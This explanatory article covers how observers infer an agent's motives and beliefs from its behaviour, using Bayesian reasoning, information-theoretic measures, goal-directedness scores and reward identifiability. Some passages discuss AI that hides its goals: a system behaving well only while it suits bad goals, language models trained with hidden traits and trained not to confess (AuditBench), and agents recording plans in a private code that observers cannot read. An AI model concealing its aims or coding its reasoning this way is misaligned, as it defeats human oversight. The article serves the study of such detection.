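# How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its motivations and beliefs

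## What an observer tries to infer from behaviour

An observer tries to work backwards from what an agent does to what it wants and what it believes to be true or right. People do this with one another all the time, and researchers in psychology, machine learning and game design have built formal versions of the task. It is difficult because one action usually fits more than one inner state. Suppose an agent stops on the road to help a merchant whose cart has lost a wheel. It may be acting out of kindness, obeying a local law that requires travellers to help, or trying to win the merchant's trust so that it can rob him next week. An observer who sees only the repair cannot tell which explanation is correct.

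Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, describe simulated game characters who help out of moral obligation, out of compassion, because a rule demands it, or to keep the world in balance. The help looks alike in every case. Even calling it "help" takes some inference. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how people judge, from actions alone, whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. An observer who correctly infers that a character is helping still does not know the character's motive.

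In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that adults see intentions in simple shapes moving about a screen. Social psychologists now call the search for the causes or intentions behind behaviour "attributional inference", and *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) applies the idea to language models that have to work out what other agents intend. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who pauses in the street, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind, or perhaps she had just posted a letter and was going to her next errand. They call the problem "ill-posed" because the observation alone does not determine the answer, so the observer has to use prior knowledge about what people tend to want.

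In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning programs try to recover an agent's reward from examples of its behaviour. Game researchers have tried to identify types of player from their moves. More recently, the question has become practical for people who oversee AI agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system with bad goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals, like the helper who plans a robbery. They also write that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to such systems.

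### Agents, behaviour and observers

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation. Examples include a person, a character in a game, a triangle moving through an animated maze, and a language model (a program that produces text) with access to tools such as web search.

Behaviour is a sequence of actions in situations. The situations matter as much as the actions, since helping a merchant while a guard watches is weaker evidence of kindness than helping him on an empty road. *MotiveBench* (2025), a set of test questions about motives, defines behaviour as the result of a scenario, a person's characteristics and a motivation acting together. The order of actions matters too, because two players can finish a game with the same gold after playing very differently. Starace and Soule cite earlier work in which classifying players' temperaments from patterns in the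 sequence of play worked 35% better than using raw game statistics.

Researchers studying language models also have to decide what counts as behaviour. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a basic model's behaviour is its text output, while a tool-using model's behaviour can include the searches it makes and the code it runs before answering. Some researchers examine only the final output, while others examine the intermediate steps. An observer who sees those steps has more evidence, so two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions about how much its behaviour reveals.

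The observer making the inference may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort cases into categories) or another language model. Observers who can question the agent or place it in situations they choose have a considerable advantage over those who only watch.

A motivation is what the agent is trying to get or do. Starace and Soule give each character one of four motivations: gathering wealth, staying safe, exploring, or finishing in as few actions as possible. The definition in *MotiveBench* is broader and includes needs and emotional states, so even this word can mean different things in different studies.

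### Two meanings of "belief"

"Belief" is a more difficult term. Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly use it for what an agent takes to be true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it (a factual belief) and wants one (a motivation). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by how they relate to the world. A belief can be true or false, while a desire can only be satisfied or unsatisfied. If the fridge is empty, Sydney was mistaken about the beer but not in wanting it.

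An experiment in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) shows how an observer can infer an agent's beliefs and desires at the same time. In an animated scene, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one is always absent. The student sees the Korean truck, walks past it, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, even though that truck never appeared on the screen.

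Other studies use "belief" to mean an agent's values. In *What Are Belief Systems?*, Usó-Doménech and Nescolarde-Selva describe a belief system as a structure of interrelated norms organised largely by ideas of "good" and "bad". They warn that the term is confusing because psychologists, political scientists and anthropologists use it in different ways. Starace and Soule also use "belief" to mean values, and sort their characters by the nine "alignments" of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Each alignment combines a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude towards rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). "Moral categories" is a clearer name for these, since "alignment" means something else in AI research.

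The merchant's helpers show the difference. The kind helper and the law-abiding one differ in belief system, while the would-be robber has a different motivation, which is to get the merchant's goods. Another helper might have mistaken the merchant for an old friend, which would be an error of factual belief. Belief systems and factual beliefs overlap somewhat, because a belief system in the sense of Usó-Doménech and Nescolarde-Selva also contains claims about what exists, such as a god or a conspiracy, and those are true or false. The nine moral categories exclude such claims.

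Results about factual beliefs and results about belief systems therefore should not be treated as measures of one ability, partly because the evidence differs. An observer can often see what an agent saw, and can infer what the agent probably thinks from that as well as from what it did. The model that Baker and colleagues built for the food trucks uses both kinds of evidence. Knowing what the student could see reveals a good deal about where he thought the trucks were, but almost nothing about his values, such as whether he is kind.

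The studies also score inferences differently, so a score from one cannot be converted into a score from another. Starace and Soule count how often a classifier names the right moral category. Baker and colleagues measure how closely a computer model's inferences agree with those of human viewers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses some of a language model's answers about an uncertain event to infer a single number for its degree of belief, then checks how well that number predicts the model's other answers.

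### Narrowing the candidates

Behaviour seldom singles out one inner state, but it often makes some less likely. That is partial inference. The observer begins with a set of candidate explanations, each with a base rate, meaning how common it is among the agents in question before anyone has seen them act. Each action then raises or lowers a candidate's probability according to how strongly that candidate would have led one to expect the action:

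P(motive | action) ∝ P(action | motive) × P(motive)

Suppose that of 100 travellers, 60 are kind, 30 merely obey the law and 10 are planning a robbery. All of them help a merchant where the law requires it. Later, each meets a merchant where there is no such law. This time, 90% of the kind travellers help, as do 90% of the would-be robbers, because they still want to earn trust. Only 20% of the law-abiding travellers help again.

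| Reason for helping | Travellers at the start | Help where the law requires it | Help again where no law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Obedience to the law | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Winning trust for a robbery | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 69 |

The observer learns nothing from the first good deed, because everyone performs it. After the second, the merely law-abiding make up about 9% of those who have helped both times, down from 30% at the start. But there are still six kind travellers for every robber, and further roadside repairs won't change that ratio as long as both groups behave alike. To separate them, the observer needs a situation in which they would act differently, such as finding a merchant asleep beside an open strongbox.

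An observer who answers "kindness" for everyone who helped twice is right 78% of the time, but the same answer would have been right 60% of the time before anyone had done anything. The observer also misses every robber. If 95 of 100 travellers were kind, an observer could score 95% by answering "kindness" for everyone, without watching any of them. So an accuracy figure means little until the reader knows which answers were available and how common each was.

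The number of possible answers matters for the same reason. In the earlier personality studies that Starace and Soule collect, accuracy ranges from 65 to 86% with two possible answers and from 40 to 55% with sixteen personality types. If the types are equally common, blind guessing would be right 50% of the time with two answers and about 6% of the time with sixteen, so the lower scores may well be more impressive.

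Some tests give the observer no fixed list of options. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an investigator program questioned language models that each had one planted trait, then described the trait in its own words. The program made ten guesses, and a language model judge counted a success if any of them matched. Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. It is hard to set a chance baseline for that figure, because anyone familiar with the usual faults of language models would sometimes correctly guess a trait such as flattery by luck in ten tries, and how often can't be calculated by simply counting options.

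The risk with a closed list is that it may omit the true explanation. If the traveller was repaying an old debt, an observer who can choose only from kindness, law and robbery will settle on a wrong answer, and more evidence may only make him more confident in it.

### Where the right answer comes from

To score an inference, researchers need a ground truth, a right answer they know independently of the observer's guess. They have three main ways of getting one.

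Researchers can assign a role by prompt, giving a language model written instructions about what kind of agent to be. Starace and Soule do this with 36 profiles, which combine nine moral categories with four motivations. The method takes little effort and can produce any number of labelled agents, but the label only records what the researchers told the model to be, and a model can drift out of character. Starace and Soule therefore score each episode of play for consistency with the assigned profile and keep only those that reach 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the agents whose behaviour did not show their profile, which are presumably the ones an observer would find hardest to read, so the resulting accuracy applies only to agents that act in character.

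An instruction also doesn't necessarily account for everything an agent does. Arghal and colleagues told a language model to reach a goal square on a grid and, in some trials, added a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. It may have acquired a second aim or misunderstood the task, and the label "reach the goal square" doesn't cover either possibility.

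A second method is to train the objective into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden traits, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained some versions on conversations that displayed the trait and others on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. At test time, the instructions gave the model a fictitious name and did not mention the trait. To check that the training had worked, they ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its trait. Every trained model showed its trait more strongly than the original model did.

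Training a trait into a model provides better evidence than prompting for it, because the disposition persists when nobody asks for it. But the check for the trait only tests behaviour, so it can confirm that the model flatters but not whether it has an aim in doing so. Some of the planted traits, such as inventing citations, hardly look like aims. Training an agent in this way could guarantee that it helps merchants without showing why it does.

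Researchers can also build a situation so that they know in advance what an agent believes or wants. In the nicotine studies that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, experimenters give some smokers real cigarettes and others cigarettes without nicotine, then tell half of each group that theirs contain nicotine and the other half that they do not. Provided the smokers trust the experimenters, the experimenters know what each person believes, whether or not it is true. The food-truck scenes partly work this way, because the designers placed the trucks and walls and so know what the student could see at every step. They have no such check on his taste for Mexican food, because the student is a triangle on a screen. Baker and colleagues instead compared their model with the ratings of human viewers, but a model can agree with viewers without being right. In general, this method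 suits factual beliefs better than motivations, because an experimenter can control what someone sees or hears far more easily than what he wants.

Normally, nobody has set the motivations of human beings, or of AI agents whose aims, if they have any, came out of ordinary training. The observer then has no label to check an inference against, and usually no agreed list of candidate motivations or their base rates. Asking the agent is of limited use, since a kind person and a would-be robber will both say they are kind.

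The observer can still predict what the agent will do. Smolin and Wilder asked a range of language models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, and found that for the most capable models a single inferred degree of belief predicted the remaining answers well. Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires just when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, good prediction is all the ground truth there could be. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks there is a further fact about why the agent acts, since "it will help the merchant" is an equally good prediction for the kind traveller and the robber until the day of the robbery.

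## How to measure the information in behaviour against random guessing

Suppose an observer watches 240 simulated agents. Each agent wants wealth, safety, exploration or speed, and there are 60 of each kind. After watching an agent, the observer names one motivation. The researchers assigned the motivations, so they can enter the answers in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true motivation and a column for each answer. Nearly all the usual measures of an observer's success are calculated from this table, but they can lead to very different conclusions.

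Three imaginary observers show how. Observer A always recognises the right pair (wealth or safety, as against exploration or speed) but can't tell the two members of a pair apart, so it tosses a coin. Observer B is right half the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three motivations. Observer C has the names mixed up. It answers "safety" for every agent that wants wealth and "wealth" for every agent that wants safety, and it swaps exploration and speed in the same way. Their answers about the 60 wealth-seekers look like this, and the other three rows of each matrix follow the same pattern:

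| Observer | "Wealth" | "Safety" | "Exploration" | "Speed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

### Counting right answers

Accuracy is the share of agents for which the observer gives the right answer:

accuracy = right answers / all answers

A and B each get 120 of the 240 agents right, so both score 50%. C scores 0%.

The chance level is the accuracy of someone who guesses without watching. For K equally common motivations it is 1/K, which is 25% here. When some motivations are more common than others, a guesser who knows the base rates does best by giving the most common answer every time:

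majority-class chance level = the largest base rate

For the 60 kind travellers, 30 law-abiding ones and 10 would-be robbers, always guessing kindness gives the majority-class level of 60%, while picking one of the three explanations at random gives 33%. An observer who scored 50% would do better than random guessing but worse than always guessing kindness. The majority-class level is usually the fairer comparison for a trained classifier, because the classifier can learn the base rates from its training examples.

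There are two common ways of setting accuracy against chance:

times-chance ratio = accuracy / chance level

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

A and B have a times-chance ratio of 2 and a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.33, which means their accuracy is a third of the way from random guessing to perfect. The ratio is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because its maximum depends on the number of possible answers. A perfect observer scores 4 with four equally common motivations and 36 with 36 equally common profiles, the number in the study by Starace and Soule, which reports such a ratio. A ratio of 2 means 50% accuracy with four answers but under 6% with 36, while chance-corrected accuracy falls from 0.33 to 0.03.

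None of these figures shows how the observer does on one particular motivation. Recall and precision do:

recall for wealth = wealth-seekers called "wealth" / all wealth-seekers

precision for wealth = wealth-seekers called "wealth" / all agents called "wealth"

Someone who can't afford to miss a wealth-seeker cares most about recall, and someone who will act on the label cares most about precision. A and B both answer "wealth" 60 times and are right 30 times, so for both of them recall and precision are 50%. F1 combines the two into one number that is low if either of them is low, and macro-F1 averages F1 over all the motivations:

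F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = the sum of the K values of F1 / K

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each motivation, so a rare motivation counts as much as a common one. With 95 kind travellers and five robbers, answering "kindness" every time is 95% accurate but gives a macro-F1 of only 0.49, because the F1 for the robbers is zero.

### Counting bits

A and B score the same on all these measures, but A has learned more, because after watching an agent A can rule out two of the four motivations and B can't rule out any. Information theory captures this difference by measuring uncertainty about the agent's motivation before and after the observer's answer.

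Entropy is the uncertainty beforehand. If p(y) is the base rate of motivation y, then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With four equally likely motivations, the entropy is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. Unequal base rates lower the entropy. For the travellers, it is 1.30 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the three explanations were equally common, because anyone who knows the base rates already has a good idea of the answer.

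Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about the true motivation Y on learning the observer's answer Ŷ:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

When A answers "wealth", the agent wants either wealth or safety, with equal probability. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty out of 2, so A has gained 1 bit. When B answers "wealth", the probability of wealth is 1/2 and that of each other motivation is 1/6, which leaves

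½ log₂ 2 + 3 × ⅙ log₂ 6 ≈ 1.79 bits

B has therefore gained about 0.21 bits. When C answers "wealth", the agent certainly wants safety, so no uncertainty remains. C has gained the full 2 bits, even though all of C's answers are wrong.

The share of information recovered puts these gains on a scale from 0 to 1:

share of information recovered = I(Y; Ŷ) / H(Y)

Starace and Soule report this share for their classifiers. In neuroscience, *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* uses the same share to measure how well the signals in touch nerves identify a stimulus.

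| Measure | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the observer right? | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Chance level | How often would a guesser be right? | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Times-chance ratio | How many times the guesser's accuracy is that? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | How far is the observer from guessing towards perfection? | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Recall | What share of the agents with a given motivation does the observer find? | 50% | 50% | 0% |
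| Precision | How often is a given answer right? | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | How good are recall and precision when rare and common motivations count equally? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Entropy | How uncertain is the motivation beforehand? | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty does an answer remove? | 1 bit | 0.21 bits | 2 bits |
| Share of information recovered | What part of the initial uncertainty is that? | 50% | 10% | 100% |

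C's share is perfect because mutual information measures how well the answers distinguish the motivations from one another. Only accuracy shows whether the names are right. Anyone with a few labelled agents would notice the swap, translate C's answers and be right every time, but anyone without them would take "safety" to mean safety and be wrong every time. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result about a machine that assists a person whose goal it doesn't know. Rewiring the controls so that every goal produces the wrong outcome leaves the mutual information between goals and outcomes unchanged.

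Wrong answers can carry information even if the observer doesn't consistently swap one motivation for another. An observer that is never right, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other three motivations, still rules out one motivation with each answer. Each answer is therefore worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, which is twice what B gains by being right half the time. *A methodology for assessing the effect of correlations among muscle synergy activations*, a study that identifies movements from muscle signals, argues against relying on the percentage of correct answers because a signal can also show that some options are very unlikely.

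### From accuracy to information and back

Many studies publish an accuracy without the confusion matrix behind it. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the least information that an observer can have at a given error rate e when K motivations are equally likely:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The last term is the uncertainty about which other motivation is the true one when the answer is wrong, and it assumes the worst case, in which the mistakes give no clue. For an error rate of 50% and four motivations, the minimum is

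2 − 1 − 0.5 × 1.58 ≈ 0.21 bits

B gains exactly this minimum amount of information because its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three motivations. A is equally accurate but gains more because its wrong guesses are always the other motivation in the correct pair.

Stella, Cerasti and Treves (2013), in *Unveiling the metric structure of internal representations of space*, simulated a rat exploring a box and tried to work out which of 64 squares the rat was in from the activity of model brain cells. Their lower limit on the information is the Fano minimum. Their upper limit is log₂ K + log₂(accuracy), provided that no wrong answer is more common than the right one. For four motivations and 50% accuracy, the upper limit is 1 bit, which is A's score. This is nearly five times the lower limit, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the amount of information.

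Without the proviso, an observer can score exactly at chance and still know a good deal. Suppose an observer identifies a quarter of the wealth-seekers correctly and calls the rest of them "safety". It also mistakes safety for exploration, exploration for speed and speed for wealth three quarters of the time. Its accuracy is 25%, the same as blind guessing, but its answers carry 1.19 bits. We therefore need the full matrix, not just the accuracy, to tell whether an observer that scores at chance has learned anything.

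Fano's inequality also limits how accurate an observer can be with a given amount of information. An observer with 1 bit of information about four equally likely motivations can be right at most about 81% of the time. When the inequality is used to calculate a minimum amount of information from an observer's accuracy, it never overstates the information but can understate it. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues of 50,000 randomly generated situations with five possible goals, a minimum of this kind averaged 0.27 bits, while the outcomes actually carried 0.50 bits about the goal.

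### Information in the answers and in the behaviour

All these figures describe the observer's answers. Researchers usually want to know about the behaviour itself, and there the figures support a conclusion in one direction only. The motivation affects the answer only by way of the behaviour X, and for any such chain the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing a record of behaviour can't add information about the agent's motivation. *Assessing the Relevance of Specific Response Features in the Neural Code* applies the same rule to accuracy, so the best possible observer of a processed record can't be more accurate than the best possible observer of the original.

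B's 0.21 bits is therefore only a lower bound on the information in the agents' behaviour, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. For example, if the agents that want speed always skip the optional rooms and the others never do, the behaviour identifies speed perfectly, but B's score leaves this out if B uses only the amount of gold each agent collects. Similarly, Starace and Soule report the share that their classifiers recovered, and a better classifier might recover more from the same play.

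Researchers accept a lower bound on the information because the exact amount is so hard to calculate directly. A long record of behaviour can take more forms than anyone could tabulate, so *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks* uses the decoded answer in place of the full record of nerve activity. The bound is close when the behaviour falls naturally into as many kinds as there are labels. It is looser when the observer has to give the same answer, "wealth", for an agent that runs straight to the gold and for one whose behaviour only suggests that it might prefer gold.

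An observer who states probabilities loses less. The usual way to score them is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true motivation. Subtracting the score of someone who knows only the base rates gives the gain from watching:

gain = log₂ q(true motivation) − log₂ p(true motivation)

Here q is the observer's stated probability and p is the base rate. If B's stated probabilities match its accuracy, it gives 50% to its favoured motivation and about 17% to each of the others. B gains log₂(0.50/0.25), or 1 bit, when its favoured motivation is correct and loses about 0.58 bits when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.21 bits, the same as B's mutual information.

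Now suppose B is overconfident and gives 97% to its favoured motivation and 1% to each of the others. It gains 1.96 bits when right and loses 4.64 when wrong, an average loss of 1.34 bits per agent. Its accuracy is still 50%, but anyone relying on its probabilities would do better to ignore them. An observer that gives zero probability to something true has an infinite loss. With enough cases, the average gain cannot exceed the mutual information between motivation and behaviour, so the average gain is another lower bound on that information.

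### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited skill and time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an enemy's encrypted messages to show why this can mislead. By this measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but an eavesdropper who can't break it learns nothing.

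They replace the ideal observer with a chosen class V of observers, such as all classifiers of a certain design. The log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, and usable information is the amount by which the behaviour lets the best observer in the class reduce it:

usable information = lowest average log loss without X − lowest average log loss with X

Both minimums are over the observers in V. If V contains every possible observer, usable information equals mutual information. V must allow its observers to ignore the evidence, so that usable information is never negative.

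This measure violates the data-processing inequality. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it raises the usable information for human readers from about zero to a useful amount. The same would be true of agents that recorded their plans in a private code. Someone without the key could use none of the information in a complete log of their actions, even if the log held all 2 bits about their motivations.

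Usable information is a more practical measure than mutual information, and it is often the only one of the two that researchers can estimate in a study of behaviour. If classifiers of five different designs all fail to tell kind agents from law-abiding ones, that is evidence that classifiers of those designs can't use the behaviour to distinguish them. It becomes evidence that the behaviour itself lacks this information only as more powerful observers also fail.

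Another advantage of usable information is that Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating it from a sample. For typical classes of observer, this limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and more flexible classes need more data. Researchers can also calculate a value for each case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which can be negative when evidence makes the observer's prediction worse, as in B's loss of 0.58 bits on each agent it misjudges.

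### Small samples

An observer that scores 50% on a sample of agents might do better or worse on the next sample. If there are n independent cases, the usual approximate 95% error bar on accuracy is

± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

For A and B, with 240 agents, the error bar is about 6 percentage points either way. With 40 agents it would be 15 or 16 points, which is small enough to distinguish 50% from a chance level of 25% but too large to distinguish it from 60%. To get the error bar on a times-chance ratio, divide the error bar on the accuracy by the chance level. The ratio of 2 is therefore uncertain by about 0.25 with 240 agents. The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. It gives C an error bar of zero, although 240 failures in a row are compatible with a true accuracy of 1%.

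The formula for the error bar assumes that the cases are independent. Moves by the same agent often aren't, because a classifier that mislabels one will probably mislabel others. If the classifier labels 100 moves from each of 240 agents, the formula gives an error bar of 0.6 points for the 24,000 labels. The true uncertainty is much closer to 6 points, because there are only 240 agents.

Mutual information has a further problem, which is that small samples make it too large on average. Even if an observer guesses blindly, some answers will happen to coincide with some motivations more than others, and the calculation treats every such accident as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error for a table with r rows and s columns:

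upward bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

For a four-by-four table with 240 agents, the bias is about 0.03 bits, which hardly matters. With 40 agents it is about 0.16 bits, so a blind guesser would appear to know nearly as much as B really does. The bias is much larger for large tables. With 36 profiles, the formula gives 0.88 bits even with 1,000 agents.

Subtracting the bias works well when there are many cases for each cell of the table, but the correction becomes unreliable when there are few. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of artificial neural networks, reports corrected values as low as −3.2 bits, although true mutual information cannot be negative. A variant of the formula in *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* counts only the kinds of response that actually occur.

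Shuffling is an alternative that needs no formula. Researchers randomly reassign the true labels among the agents, recalculate the mutual information and repeat this many times. Any information that remains must be accidental, and is a measure of the bias. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* subtracts the result of 100 such shuffles, which slightly understates the information when the true value is high. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) warn in *MINT*, a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, that this bias can be as large as the true information. They also use shuffled data to test whether a result could have arisen by chance.

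The simplest safeguard is to publish the confusion matrix. *Analyzing an organism's sensors using Maximum Entropy (MaxEnt) models* argues for this because the matrix gives more detail than the single number and may be easier to estimate. Readers can also use the matrix to calculate whichever of the measures they prefer.

### When there is no right answer to check against

A confusion matrix needs a ground truth, and for most agents there isn't one. An observer can still test a supposed goal by how well it predicts the agent's actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG still uses random guessing as the baseline, but for predictions of the agent's actions rather than its goals.

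Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The supposed goal is to get the cheese. To derive predictions from the goal without assuming that the mouse is perfect at pursuing it, they consider a whole family of policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a single decision, the policies have the form

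π_β(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected payoff of the action)

The number β stands for competence. At zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably. Each policy in the family is the most random one that achieves its average payoff, so it assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. MEG takes the β that predicts the real actions best and compares the result with a uniformly random policy:

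MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1 / number of available actions)]

The sum is over the agent's decisions. For the mouse, the best prediction has an average log score of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms; in bits, MEG is 0.28. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so a MEG value is hard to interpret without it.

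In a larger test, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. The score of an agent pursuing the goal perfectly also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

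If the observer has no goal in mind, a program can search through many possible goals and keep the one with the highest score. This score stayed high with the enlarged target, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if it wanted only those. The search favoured a narrower goal than the agent's real one. A high score shows that some goal predicts the actions well, but the agent may be pursuing a different one.

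MEG gives the same score to an agent that always seeks an outcome and to one that always avoids it. A mouse that fled from the cheese every time would also score 0.69. As with observer C, the behaviour is perfectly regular but the label is backwards. For MEG, MacDermott and colleagues point out that putting a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than random would fix this.

The choice of what the goal may refer to is harder to fix. Any agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards performing the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes in the world, and they note that we would learn little from a language model's score with respect to its own text. But someone still has to choose the outcomes, and if they leave out something the agent cares about, its score may be misleadingly low.

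*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The score's dependence on the chosen outcomes supports part of that criticism. The score isn't arbitrary, since two researchers who use the same outcomes and situations should get the same answer. But it depends on both the agent and those choices, so changing either can change it. Two almost identical agents can receive very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the world.

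Computing MEG also requires the researcher to run other policies in the same environment, because a log of past actions doesn't show what an agent with the supposed goal would do there. Running them is easy in a grid world but difficult when the agent sends emails to real people.

Even with full access, the score can point to the wrong motive. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent's actions affect its final aim only through some intermediate result, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final aim. A traveller who mends a merchant's cart only to win his trust would therefore score at least as high for mending carts as for winning trust.

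## What behaviour cannot settle, however much is seen

An observer can't tell kind travellers from would-be robbers as long as both act alike, even after a thousand good deeds. A motive is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would single it out. Much of the theory of identifiability comes from inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with an agent that always chooses well and knows its surroundings. The motives of such an agent are the easiest to infer, and the task gets harder as those assumptions are relaxed.

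### Many rewards, one policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The observer also knows the agent's policy, but not its reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen. The agent maximises its total reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

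Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there is usually a large set of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a list R of payoffs, one for each state. The policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

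(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to a future at least as good as any other step would. Inequalities like these rule out some reward functions but typically leave a whole region of others possible. R = 0 always satisfies them, because any behaviour is consistent with wanting nothing.

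Some of the remaining ambiguity is only a matter of units. Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts in dollars or cents.

Other differences look more substantial. Suppose a courier walks from home across a bridge to the market, where she gets a reward of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A second courier gets 4.5 for stepping onto the bridge and only 5 at the market. She also loses 5 if she turns back from the bridge and 0.5 for each time step she stands still on it. The trip from home is worth 9 to both couriers. The second gains nothing by walking back and forth, because the loss of 5 for turning back comes one step later and, once discounted, cancels the 4.5 she got for stepping onto the bridge. Both couriers will always take the same route, although the second seems to enjoy reaching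 the bridge.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue the changes of reward that leave behaviour the same in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The couriers' rewards differ by "potential shaping", which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state (here 5 to the bridge and 0 to all others). Shaping never changes the optimal policy in any environment with the same γ. An observer who confuses the couriers will be wrong about what they enjoy but will predict their behaviour perfectly.

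Redistribution is more dangerous, because motivations that lead to the same choice now can lead to different choices when the odds change. A broken signpost sends half the travellers on a road to a village and half to a monastery. One traveller takes the road even though he could stay at home for a certain payoff of 4. He could value the village at 10 and the monastery at nothing, or the other way round, since the road is worth 5 on average in either case. After someone mends the signpost, 90% of travellers reach the village. The road is now worth 9 to a man who likes villages and 1 to a man who likes monasteries, so the first still sets out and the second stays at home.

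| What the observer can't tell | Effect on predictions in the same environment | Effect on predictions in a new one |
|---|---|---|
| The units and the background level of reward | None | None |
| Whether rewards come early or late along a route (shaping) | None | None, if the discount factor is the same |
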